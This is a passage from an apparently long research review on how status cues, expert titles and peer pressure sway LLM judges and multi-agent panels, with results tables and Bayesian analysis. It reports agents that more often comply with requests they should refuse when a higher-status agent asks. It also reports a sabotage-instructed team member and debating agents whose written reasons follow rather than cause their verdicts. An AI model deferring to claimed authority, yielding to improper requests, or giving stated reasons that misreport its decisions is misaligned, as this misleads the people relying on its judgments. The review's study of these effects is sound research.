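Mammen and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour from the inside. As a language model processes text, each of its layers reads a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. Researchers can record this list, compare it across prompts, and alter it while the model is running. The method here, which the field calls steering, has four steps:

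1. Take about 30 questions from each field and write four correct answers to each, in the styles of the four ranks. The answers differ in technical depth, confidence and tone. None of them mentions a job title.
2. Run the professor-style answers and the high-schooler-style answers through the model separately, and record the residual stream at every layer.
3. At each layer, average the recordings for each style and subtract one average from the other:

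   v = mean(professor style) − mean(high-schooler style).

The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space from novice-sounding to expert-sounding text. The model then reads a question with an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer, while v is subtracted from its residual stream.

Subtracting the direction raised accuracy after misleading expert endorsements, with little effect on accuracy in ordinary questions. Adding it made the models trust low-ranking endorsers more. The largest effects came from the middle layers, but their size is hard to state because the paper shows them in a chart and gives no figures in its text. The subtraction "neutralizes" the bias according to the conclusion, but only reduces it according to the appendix.

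The endorsements in the test contain a job title and no expert prose, whereas v came from style alone. If removing v weakens the effect of the title, the model probably represents sounding like an expert and being called one in overlapping ways. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (2026) tests the two separately by measuring models' behavior on questions designed to catch common misconceptions. For some open models, a sophisticated tone produced more deference than a stated credential did. A judge on a panel could therefore gain influence by writing like a specialist, whatever it is called.

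The expert-style answers were also more confident and more technical, so v may instead capture confidence, and subtracting it may make the model less responsive to any endorsement. Subtracting a random direction of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to v. Subtracting v when the physician is right would show whether the method removes a bias or just the physician's influence. If it just removes the influence, the model would also lose much of the 38 points it gained when the physician was right.

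### Senior and junior speakers

An endorser who appears only in a single line at the end of a question has no chance to argue. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) studied longer exchanges between two agents of unequal status. They used 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, and head coach and assistant coach, and gave each agent a short personal description to match its role. Human annotators checked a sample of 50 pairs and saw a difference in status in 96.5% of cases.

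The persuasion test used opening arguments from an existing collection of persuasive dialogues on subjects such as school budgets and self-driving cars. These are mostly matters of opinion, so a change of mind isn't an error. One agent had to persuade the other, and the persuader was senior in half of the conversations. GPT-5 then judged whether the other agent had been persuaded, partly or fully. Human annotators agreed with roughly 80% of the judgments they checked.

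| Model | Junior persuader succeeds | Senior persuader succeeds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |

The senior persuader did better with all six models, but the gaps are small compared with those in the medical questions. Their precision is also unclear. The appendix describes ten conversations for each pair of roles. With a sample that small, a gap of 6 points would be about as large as its standard error, but the published percentages don't fit a sample of that size.

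The gap could have several causes. The agents wrote their own messages after the opening, so the senior ones may have argued more forcefully, and no run used fixed messages as the one by Choi and colleagues did. The roles were also reversed together, so a senior persuader always faced a junior listener, and a model asked to play a junior employee may give way because that suits the part.

Vijjini and colleagues also measured whether status affected how the agents talked. In earlier research on people, leaders said "we" more and "I" less than others did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 showed this pattern most strongly. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3-Medium did not show it at all, yet they had some of the largest persuasion gaps. Status can therefore strongly affect either how a model talks or how easily it is persuaded without strongly affecting the other.

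The effect of status hardly changed as the conversations went on. Between turn 5 and turn 15, the gap fell from 6.1 to 5.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.9 to 5.1 for Qwen and from 2.9 to 2.8 for GPT-5. The researchers conclude that status matters most in the first few exchanges. The figures do suggest that most of the effect is present by turn 5, much as agreement in the ChatEval panels mostly levelled off after turn 4, but the gap shrinks only very slightly after that.

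In a separate test, agents dealing with a higher-status agent were also somewhat more likely to go along with requests they should have refused.

Vijjini and colleagues then added a definition of authority bias to the prompt and asked the models to show none. GPT-5's gap between the senior and lower-ranked persuaders shrank from 2.5 points to 0.2 because it was now rarely persuaded by either. Its persuasion rate fell from 18.2% to 1.8% for the senior persuader and from 15.7% to 1.6% for the lower-ranked one, which left the senior persuader's small relative advantage about the same. Llama 3.1 8B kept a gap of 4.9 points under the same instruction.

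### Does size help, and does a supervisor count for more than a peer?

Vijjini and colleagues suggest that larger models are less swayed by status. Their main evidence is that the gap falls from 6.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.6 in Llama 3.1 70B, with a smaller drop between two sizes of Qwen. But the appendix gives the 70B model gaps of 5.2 to 5.6 points, depending on the turn, which would make it almost as susceptible as the 8B model. GPT-4.1's gap is also larger in the appendix, at about 6 points. Only GPT-5's gap is clearly lower in both sets of figures.

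Huang, Kwak and An (2026) provide a useful check in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, because most of their questions have known answers. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and whether a text is hateful, which is more open to dispute. Each model read false arguments written by GPT-4o, over up to four turns. In some runs, a note attributed the message to someone in a supervisory role, and in others to a member of the model's own group. Comparing these runs helps separate the effect of rank from the effect of naming a source.

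The table shows the share of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | No source | Peer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 74.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% | 44.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.5% | 29.0% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.7% | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 38.5% | 41.4% |
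| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.8% |

Attributing a false argument to a supervisor instead of a peer lowered resistance by about 5 points in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and made little difference in the two Qwen models. Mistral 7B resisted false arguments far better when they came with any source than when they came with none, and slightly better still when the source was a supervisor. Llama 3.2 3B accepted nearly every false argument, so no label could lower its resistance much further.

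Larger models weren't consistently better at resisting wrong answers here. Qwen 2.5 7B kept its right answers more often than the version with ten times as many parameters. Among the Llama models, the supervisor had a clear effect only on the large one, which had more resistance to begin with.

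## Do models follow a title or a record of being right?

A judge is often right to defer to a better-informed colleague. To say that a panel defers too much or too little, we need some idea of how far a judge should move toward a colleague's view, which we can calculate with Bayes' rule in simple cases.

### How far should a judge move?

Suppose a judge compares two answers, with no ties allowed, and is 70% sure that answer 1 is better. A colleague who picks the better answer 90% of the time then prefers answer 2. If answer 1 really is better, the colleague has made a mistake, which happens 10% of the time. If answer 2 is better, the colleague is right, which happens 90% of the time. The judge's confidence in answer 1 should therefore fall to

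(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21,

and the judge should switch. If the colleague is right only 70% of the time, the same sum gives 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5, so the judge has no reason to prefer either answer.

The colleague's title doesn't appear in the formula, so it can matter only by changing the judge's estimate of how often the colleague is right. Among people, a title often should change that estimate, because most professors had to learn a good deal to get theirs. But if a developer names one of two copies of a model "Expert", the name is no evidence that this copy is right more often, unless the name itself improves its work, which the developer could check. Once a judge knows how often a colleague is right on similar questions, even an earned title should add little.

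The formula also assumes that the judge and the colleague make mistakes independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both copies are right 70% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, agreement should raise the judge's confidence from 70% to 84%. If shared mistakes lead them to give the same verdict on 90% of questions, agreement should raise it only to 72%. Disagreement should still lower it to 50%, since the copies are equally accurate, but they now disagree on only 10% of questions. On most questions, then, the second opinion should barely change the judge's confidence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, three copies of a model that did not communicate with each other corrected errors only about as well as two independent voters would.

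### A professor with a poor record

The same paper contains the most direct comparison of titles and records. The researchers gave each of three open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) a multiple-choice question, its own earlier argument for one option, and a peer's argument for another. In six versions, a short description presented the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on that kind of question. A seventh version had no description.

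All six descriptions were the same length, so length can't explain any difference in their effects. The researchers paired each description with both strong and weak arguments and balanced which option the peer supported.

The model had to answer at once, and the researchers read the probability it gave to each option. If X is its earlier answer and Y the peer's, they calculated the margin

m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

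A rise in m means the model has moved towards the peer, and a rise of 0.69 doubles the odds of Y against X. Under Bayes' rule with two options, a peer who is right 90% of the time should raise m by log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time should raise it by about 0.85.

| Change in the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of ordinary person (record unknown) | +0.077 | +0.011 | +0.793 |
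| Strong record instead of poor (ordinary person) | +0.560 | +0.876 | +1.905 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.203 | −0.985 | −0.966 |

The peer's record had more effect than its title in every model. Suppose a model gives 70% to its own answer and 30% to the peer's. Promoting the peer from ordinary person to professor would raise the 30% to 32% in Qwen, leave it at 30% in Llama and raise it to 49% in Gemma. Improving the peer's record from poor to strong would raise it to 43% in Qwen, 51% in Llama and 74% in Gemma. These figures apply each model's average shift to a single made-up case, but they show that the title had a substantial effect on Gemma and that a change in the record would often leave Qwen's answer unchanged.

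However, the contrast between records is wider than the contrast between titles, because a poor record is the opposite of a strong one, while an ordinary person only lacks a professor's standing. Comparing a strong record with an unknown one would match the title contrast more closely. Some of the record's lead over the title may therefore come from the choice of descriptions, which matters most for Gemma, where the lead is smallest.

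A professor with a poor record moved all three models less than a peer with no description. Among peers with poor records, being a professor rather than an ordinary person made no clear difference in Qwen (+0.010) and reduced the peer's influence in Llama (−0.383) and Gemma (−0.097). Qwen's result is roughly what Bayes' rule implies, since a title adds little information once the record is known. The penalty in Llama is harder to justify. Llama may treat a professor who is often wrong as less reliable than an ordinary person who is often wrong, but the experiment can't show this.

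These title effects are small, but the board-certified physician in the study by Mammen and colleagues had a very large effect. Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested in both studies, followed the physician but ignored professors both times. This suggests that the effect depends more on the particular title and subject than on rank in general. The physician was also presented without arguments or any mention of a record, so the model had less other information to use.

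A stated record deserves some suspicion too. A true record is evidence, but in this experiment the researchers assigned both records and titles without regard to which answer was right, and the models couldn't verify either one. A panel that trusts whatever the prompt says about past accuracy would be as easy to mislead as one that trusts titles, and perhaps easier.

### Is the title missing or just unused?

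A small effect could mean that a model barely registers the title. To test this in Qwen, the researchers looked at its hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model just before it answers. A simple classifier could use that list to tell professors from ordinary people. Given one prompt of each kind, it would rank the professor's higher about 85% of the time. So Qwen's hidden state did contain the information, but the title had little effect on its answers.

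They then swapped hidden states between prompts. In effect, they ran the model on a question where the peer had a strong record, copied the hidden state, and pasted it into a run where the same peer had a poor record. If the model's answer moves towards the peer's, something in the difference between the two states must affect the answer. They did the same with professors and ordinary people.

The change in record might have a larger effect simply because it alters more of the numbers by larger amounts, so the researchers scaled the two changes to the same overall size. After scaling, the record still had about four times the effect of the title in Qwen and 14 times in Llama, though the interval for Llama was very wide (7 to 70). In Gemma the ratio was only 1.4. The researchers made the swap in the last layer, right before the answer, so we can't tell from it where in the model the title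 loses its influence.

### The weight of one's own words

Models also responded very differently depending on whether a message was presented as their own. In another experiment, the researchers took real first-round discussions between copies of the same model and swapped the two arguments without changing their wording. The model being tested then saw its peer's argument as its own latest opinion, and its own argument as the peer's. The researchers also varied where the model's "own" opinion appeared in the prompt, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of position.

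Presenting a text as the reader's own raised its margin by 0.749 in Qwen, 1.086 in Llama and 1.302 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by between two and four. Moving the text to a different position changed the margin by about 0.03 at most. Claimed authorship had a larger effect than a professor's title in all three models, and a larger effect than changing a poor record to a strong one in Qwen and Llama. The two experiments used different prompts, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

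By Bayes' rule, the label should have had no effect, because all the agents were copies of one model and "my answer" was no more likely to be right than "the other agent's answer". A person has more reason to trust their own view, since they can remember how they reached it, but these models were given both arguments.

This adds to the doubt about Choi and colleagues' untitled control, where both agents were named General Public. But a shared name is a weaker hint than the explicit label in this experiment, so the effect in ChatEval could be smaller.

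The content of the message still mattered. In Qwen, a peer's reasoning with the final answer removed moved the margin by 1.31, and the bare answer moved it by 0.59. Any effect of a title would have to compete with both of these effects.

### Teams that know their expert and don't follow it

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams of models often fail to do well even when they know which member is best. If models respond to evidence of reliability, that knowledge should help them. The four agents in each team answered individually, discussed their answers for four rounds and then answered again. The team's answer was the majority of these final answers, so an expert who convinced no one had one vote in four.

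Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the information everyone shares points to the wrong order. The agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. One agent received the expert information that the others lacked.

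The score adds up how far each item in the team's ranking is from its correct place, so lower is better. A random ranking scores about 75 on average with 15 items and 5 with four candidates.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
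| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference in the two survival tasks but helped in the election task, where teams that weren't told who their expert was did worse than chance. Discussion itself does not seem to explain the teams' weaker results, because when all four agents had the expert information, the team did about as well as one expert alone (last column). This control had only nine runs per task.

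In the announcement, the agents were told that a particular member had the most accurate ranking, instructed to adopt that ranking as their baseline, and warned against averaging. This is closer to a track record than to a title like "Expert", but the teams still diluted that member's ranking. Pappu and colleagues report that human teams in earlier studies matched their best member once they knew who it was.

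The second half of the study used 100 exam and knowledge questions from each of five benchmarks. The teams mixed four models of different strength, and the strongest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If any member had already answered a question correctly, the researchers named one such member as the expert. The final column below is therefore the score a team would get by always following the right member.

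| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

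Teams that knew their expert had losses between 4% and 24% when compared with the last column. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% even when the team knows its expert, but that figure comes from teams that did *not* know. The teams that knew scored above the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but they had a hint about who was right and the single model did not. Some of the margins are also too small to mean much with 100 questions.

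The teams followed the expert most closely on SimpleQA, where they reached 60% out of a possible 62.3%. For this benchmark, an automatic tool had rewritten the announcement to include a claim that the expert's answer was known to be correct. On NASA Moon Survival, the same tool produced a prompt with a recommendation to copy the expert exactly, which reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone scored 13.6. So a strong enough instruction can make teams defer almost completely, in which case discussion can add little.

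### Why the experts lost

Pappu and colleagues attribute the losses to compromise. In one transcript, the expert refuses to move a portable heating unit up the list and gives reasons based on its knowledge of the Moon. Another agent agrees that these are good points but proposes eighth place as a compromise.

They had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such moves in about 30 discussions per task, and human annotators agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of 50 discussions. On NASA Moon Survival, teams tended to fall further behind their expert when non-experts proposed compromises more often (a correlation of 0.55) and when the expert was more willing to give ground (0.58). The gap tended to be smaller when non-experts simply gave way more often (−0.44). The correlations were stronger for the election and too weak to count as evidence in Lost at Sea. They also don't establish the cause, since a team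 that starts further from its expert has both more to compromise about and more error to remove.

In all three ranking tasks, larger teams fell further short of their expert, whether or not they knew who the expert was. Teams had two, four or eight agents, and the correlations between team size and the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. We would expect this if the agents roughly average their opinions, because the expert's share of the average falls from a half in a team of two to an eighth in a team of eight.

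Averaging can limit the harm one member does to a team. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered, though each condition had only three runs. They suggest that models may compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but they didn't compare their models with versions from before that training.

### When reliability labels do work

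In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had more success with explicit rankings of group members by sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user against one's own view. Six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, read a multiple-choice question and a user's claim about the answer. Each model judged whether the claim was correct, saw the other models' one-word verdicts, and judged again over several rounds.

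In the main condition, each model also saw a label for every peer, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". Kasprova and colleagues told the models that peers labeled less sycophantic had been more reliable at resisting a user who was wrong. They had set the labels beforehand using separate questions, based on how often each model accepted a user's claim, including claims that contradicted the answer it had given alone.

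With the best-performing labels, the accuracy of the final majority rose by 10.5 percentage points. Influence also shifted between models. When the smallest Llama model changed its verdict, the new verdict matched the previous verdict of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 21% of the time without labels and 10% of the time with them. The Qwen models accounted for more of the changes when labels were shown.

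The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because the user was wrong every time. Anything that made the models more suspicious of the user would have improved their scores, and a prompt that keeps mentioning users with incorrect views might do that by itself. The best check is a condition with random labels, which contained the same warning. Kasprova and colleagues report that random labels generally reduced sycophancy less than real ones, but they show the size of the difference only in charts.

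A low sycophancy ranking isn't the same as a record of accuracy either. By one of the study's measures, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave in to users most often, although it was the second-largest of the six. Accurately labelling it as sycophantic could lead the other models to ignore it even on questions where no user is pressuring it.

Still, the labels seem to have redirected influence, which naming the expert mostly failed to do in the survival tasks. One likely reason is that models can compromise on a ranking of 15 items but not on a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The models in this study also saw no arguments from their peers, so the labels were nearly all they had to distinguish one peer from another.

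LLM judges fall somewhere between the two. Judges who disagree can easily meet halfway on a score out of 10, or call a tie when they prefer different answers. In the study by Choi and colleagues, however, GPT-4o's General Public agent didn't use ties to compromise, since it had given up almost all of them by turn 4.

### How both mistakes can happen together

If models give every colleague about the same moderate weight, that would explain why they can follow a title with no expertise behind it in one study and ignore a real expert in another.

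A judge that trusts every colleague equally can defer too much to one and too little to another. Suppose it assumes that any colleague who disagrees with it is right 78% of the time. If the judge is 75% sure of its verdict and a copy of itself named "Expert" disagrees, its confidence falls to 46% and it switches. But the copy is right only 70% of the time, so the judge's confidence should have fallen to 56% and it should have kept its verdict. If the judge is 80% sure and a colleague who is right 90% of the time disagrees, its confidence falls to 53% and it keeps its verdict. Its confidence should have fallen to 31%, and it should have switched.

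A title makes the first mistake worse if it adds weight of its own, as the professor's title did in Gemma. A record should reduce both mistakes, but only if the judge responds to it strongly enough. Qwen moved by 0.56 between a poor record and a strong one. If "poor" means no better than a coin toss and "strong" means right 90% of the time, the shift under Bayes' rule would be 2.2. The prompts didn't define either word, so this only suggests that Qwen's response was too weak.

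None of these studies measured how much weight a judge gives to colleagues of different accuracy when their titles vary independently of that accuracy. A researcher could measure this by assigning random titles to judges of known accuracy and presenting them with their true records. A judge that weighs its colleagues sensibly would shift its judgment further toward the more accurate ones, and their titles would not affect the size of the shift.

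## What does peer influence do to the reliability of a panel's verdict?

A second or third judge is useful because it may catch a mistake the first one made. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two judges copy the third, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the panel costs three times as much as a single judge for the same accuracy.

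Copying also makes a unanimous verdict less informative. When there are only two possible verdicts, three independent judges are all wrong together 2.7% of the time, compared with 30% for judges who copy.

### Counting independent voters

Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' correctness, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The average of n such votes varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes, and a standard formula from survey statistics gives that number:

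effective independent voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 3 / 2 = 1.5 voters. This correlation would arise, for example, if two of the judges copied the third on a random half of the questions and all three voted independently on the rest. The majority would then be right 74.2% of the time, halfway between 70% for the copied votes and 78.4% for the independent ones. Adding more judges helps little, since ten judges with the same correlation count as about 1.8 voters and no panel with that correlation can reach 2.

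A panel with few effective voters can still reach accurate verdicts. If a discussion led all three judges to the right answer on 90% of questions and to the same wrong answer on the rest, the panel would count as one effective voter but still be more accurate than the independent majority. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy and independence separately.

### Debate among copies of one model

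*Who Convinced Whom?* tested groups of three agents, all copies of the same model, on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. The agents first answered alone, then read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds. In a matched condition called reflection, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. No agent in the groups had a title, so the results are about peer influence in general.

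The first two rows below cover multiple-choice questions with a known answer where every response was readable. The rows on effective voters cover all questions with a known answer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate minus initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity: debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
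| Effective voters after three rounds of debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective voters after three rounds of reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

Debate improved accuracy by about a point at most, and Llama's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Counting unreadable responses as mistakes would have raised the apparent gain to about three points, but only because the first round had more of them.

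Unanimous wrong answers became more common in all three models, rising from 6.6% to 9.8% of questions in Qwen and from 11.8% to 19.2% in Llama. After debate, 91% of Qwen's wrong group answers and 86% of Llama's were unanimous (calculated from the published rates). A developer who sends only split verdicts to a human reviewer would miss most of these mistakes.

When debate took a group from a 2–1 split to a unanimous answer, the group usually settled on the initial majority's answer (73% to 83% of cases). For Qwen and Gemma, this share was almost the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. For Llama, it was 64% when the final answer was right and 80% when it was wrong, so a dissenter's success was at least somewhat related to being right.

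The agents also worked on 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. On questions where they had first disagreed, three debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected alone. This difference is larger than the one in the table partly because selecting questions on which the agents disagreed removes the ones they all got wrong together at the start. Removing those questions makes the agents look more independent than they are.

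### Choosing first and writing the reasons afterwards

The researchers tested whether a debate transcript can show that an agent changed its answer for a good reason. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed all the reasoning it had written, and made it answer immediately after reading its peers' messages.

When agents changed their answer in debate, this immediate answer, obtained before they wrote any reasoning, already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. For changes made in reflection, the rates were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. Qwen's rate in debate was about 75% to 78% on questions about ethics and moral trade-offs, which are probably closer to a judge's work than exam questions are.

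Two further tests with Qwen help rule out simpler explanations. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between debate and reflection about the same. Inserting reasoning about a different question reduced the gap from 43 points to less than 5, mainly because changes made in reflection became much easier to predict.

An agent that chose its verdict early may still have thought about it, because it had just read its peers' arguments and may have found them convincing. The comparison with reflection is also slightly unfair because the agents ran at a temperature of 1.0. Some changes in reflection probably came from chance during writing, and those couldn't have been predicted from what the agent read beforehand. Even so, an agent's stated reasons for changing its verdict are weak evidence of what caused the change. The single judges likewise left the expert label out of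 their stated reasons.

### When would deferring to one judge help?

None of these group runs show what happens if one of the agents is called "Expert", but simple arithmetic gives some idea of what is at stake. Suppose the titled judge is right with probability p and its two colleagues are each right 70% of the time. If all three vote independently, the majority is right with probability

0.91p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.49 + 0.42p.

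If the colleagues always defer to the claimed expert, the panel is right with probability p, the expert's own accuracy. Deferring is better than taking a majority of independent votes only if p is greater than about 0.845. Deferring to a genuine expert that is right 90% of the time raises the panel's accuracy from 86.8% to 90%. If the "expert" is a renamed copy of its colleagues and is also right 70% of the time, complete deference loses the whole 8.4-point gain from having three judges.

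### Does debate make existing biases worse?

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of panel that judged pairs of answers. In the debate version, a General Public agent gives a verdict, a Critic responds, and the General Public agent revises its verdict over three rounds. In the other, several models judge separately and a meta-judge reads their judgments, then either selects one or writes its own. The study tested four biases, but not authority bias.

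The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's output. They judged 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from the CALM study's preference data. Consistency, as in CALM, is how often the verdict stayed the same after a change to the prompt. The table shows how much it differed from a single judge's consistency, averaged over models and datasets. The figures are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

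| Bias | Change to the prompt | Debate, first round | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the order of the answers | −9.4 points | +0.1 points |
| Verbosity | Lengthen one answer | −8.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Chain of thought | Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | −11.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Bandwagon | Say that most people prefer one answer | −4.4 points | −2.6 points |

Most of the loss in debate came in the first round, and two more rounds neither reversed it nor made it much worse. The meta-judge's average loss over all four biases was only 1.4 points. With larger pools of judges, the meta-judge was about as consistent as a single judge.

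Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but consistency would also fall if debate just made verdicts vary more from run to run. This second explanation is plausible because three quite different changes reduced consistency by similar amounts. Running the unaltered prompt twice, as Ye and colleagues did, would show how much of the reduction was due to bias.

The prompt also encouraged the Critic to disagree with the first verdict, while the meta-judge had no such opponent. This makes it hard to tell whether the discussion or the instruction to disagree made the verdicts less reliable. The effect depended heavily on which model was the Critic. With the Qwen model as the main judge on MT-Bench, consistency after swapping the answers fell from 77.2% to 59.4% when DeepSeek-V3 was the Critic, but only to 75.4% when Llama was.

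The bandwagon test is the closest of the four to an authority cue, since it shows the judges someone else's opinion. It had the smallest loss in debate and the largest with a meta-judge. An expert endorsement might follow the same pattern, but the study can't show this.

Ma and colleagues then replaced the Critic with an agent that used PINE, a method that removes position bias by changing how a model processes its input, so that the order of the answers doesn't affect its verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the main judge on MT-Bench, consistency after three rounds was 83.1%, compared with 64.8% when the Critic was another copy of GPT-4o-mini and 79.3% with no debate. With Llama as the main judge, the new Critic brought consistency back to about the single-judge level on MT-Bench but left it 3.5 points below that level on the other dataset.

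The agent ran on an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, so it may have helped partly by being a less persuasive opponent. A run with the unmodified Qwen model as Critic would separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one. Adding the agent to a meta-judge's pool had little effect, and the meta-judge selected the agent's judgments less often than chance.

### Model rankings

No experiment covered so far measured how titles or expert labels affect a ranking of models, so what follows is inference. A cue mostly adds noise if it appears equally often on every model's answers, but it is more dangerous if it appears more often on one model's answers, for instance because that model tends to cite invented books. Hiding the models' names, as Ma and colleagues did, doesn't remove a cue that is part of the answer.

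The experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues shows roughly how large the effect is. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it had the expert label, compared with an average of 53% over the two label orders. On the Elo scale that many leaderboards use, a rise from 53% to 62% is a gain of about 64 points. The 64-point figure is only an illustration, because it assumes that every answer from one model carries the expert label and every answer from its rival is labeled as coming from an unknown source.

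A judge's title does not inherently favor any of the models being ranked. It could still affect the ranking by giving more weight to that judge's habits, such as a preference for long answers. It could also change the number of ties, as it seems to have done for GPT-4o in the study by Choi and colleagues, and so make two similar models look more or less different than they are.

Peer influence can make a ranking look more precise than it is, even without titles. Three judges on 80 questions give 240 verdicts. If these are independent, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, but if each panel counts as only 1.05 independent voters, the standard error is about 5.5 points. The 1.05 comes from questions with known answers, so a developer would need to measure the correlation between judges separately for open comparisons.

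### Preference data

A model trained on judges' verdicts may learn to invent references if the judges prefer answers that contain them. This concern seems reasonable, but Ma and colleagues measured only verdicts and did not train a model on them, though they mention that judges are used as a source of rewards.

Peer influence could also make it less effective to clean such data by keeping only the pairs on which all judges agree. With three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, this filter would keep 37% of the pairs, and about 93% of the labels kept would be correct. If two of the judges copied the third, the filter would keep every pair, and only 70% of the labels would be correct.

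The twelve-round runs in *Who Convinced Whom?* show a milder version of this on ordinary questions. Qwen's agents were unanimous on 99.3% of questions after debate and 83.6% after reflection. On questions with a known answer, they agreed on a wrong answer 13.7% of the time after debate and 8.8% after reflection. Debate thus removed almost all the disagreement that could have marked a question as doubtful.

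### Famous authors and simulated reviewers

Researchers have tested status cues more directly in automated peer review, where a model reads a scientific paper and rates it. Many of these tests use a single reviewer, but conferences and journals usually combine several reviews into one decision.

*AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation, used language models as authors, reviewers and area chairs, who make the final decision. It assigned three reviewers to each of 523 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In some runs, it told one, two or all three reviewers that certain papers had renowned and highly accomplished authors.

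The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the accepted papers and those from a baseline run. It is the number of papers accepted in both runs divided by the number accepted in either. When weaker papers were labelled as the work of renowned authors, the index was 0.364 with one informed reviewer, 0.154 with two and 0.008 with three, at which point the two runs had almost no accepted papers in common. The decisions changed much less when the label was on stronger papers.

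The first of these figures is not very striking, because other small changes had a similar effect. The index was 0.372 when a reviewer was described as responsible and 0.297 when one was described as knowledgeable. Jin and colleagues report that 27.7% of decisions changed when all reviewers knew who wrote 10% of the papers. Because the acceptance rate was fixed, the label could directly change decisions only on those 10% and on roughly another 10% that gained or lost a place as a result. The other changes probably came from ordinary variation between runs. The fall from 0.364 to 0.008 is better evidence that the label mattered. Jin and colleagues did not compare their simulation with real review outcomes.

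### Universities and careers

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models as single reviewers on 252 ICLR submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected. They attached the same paper to authors from eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, and compared the ratings. These are the results for five of the models on rejected papers:

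| Model | Higher-ranked university rated higher | Lower-ranked university rated higher | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% |
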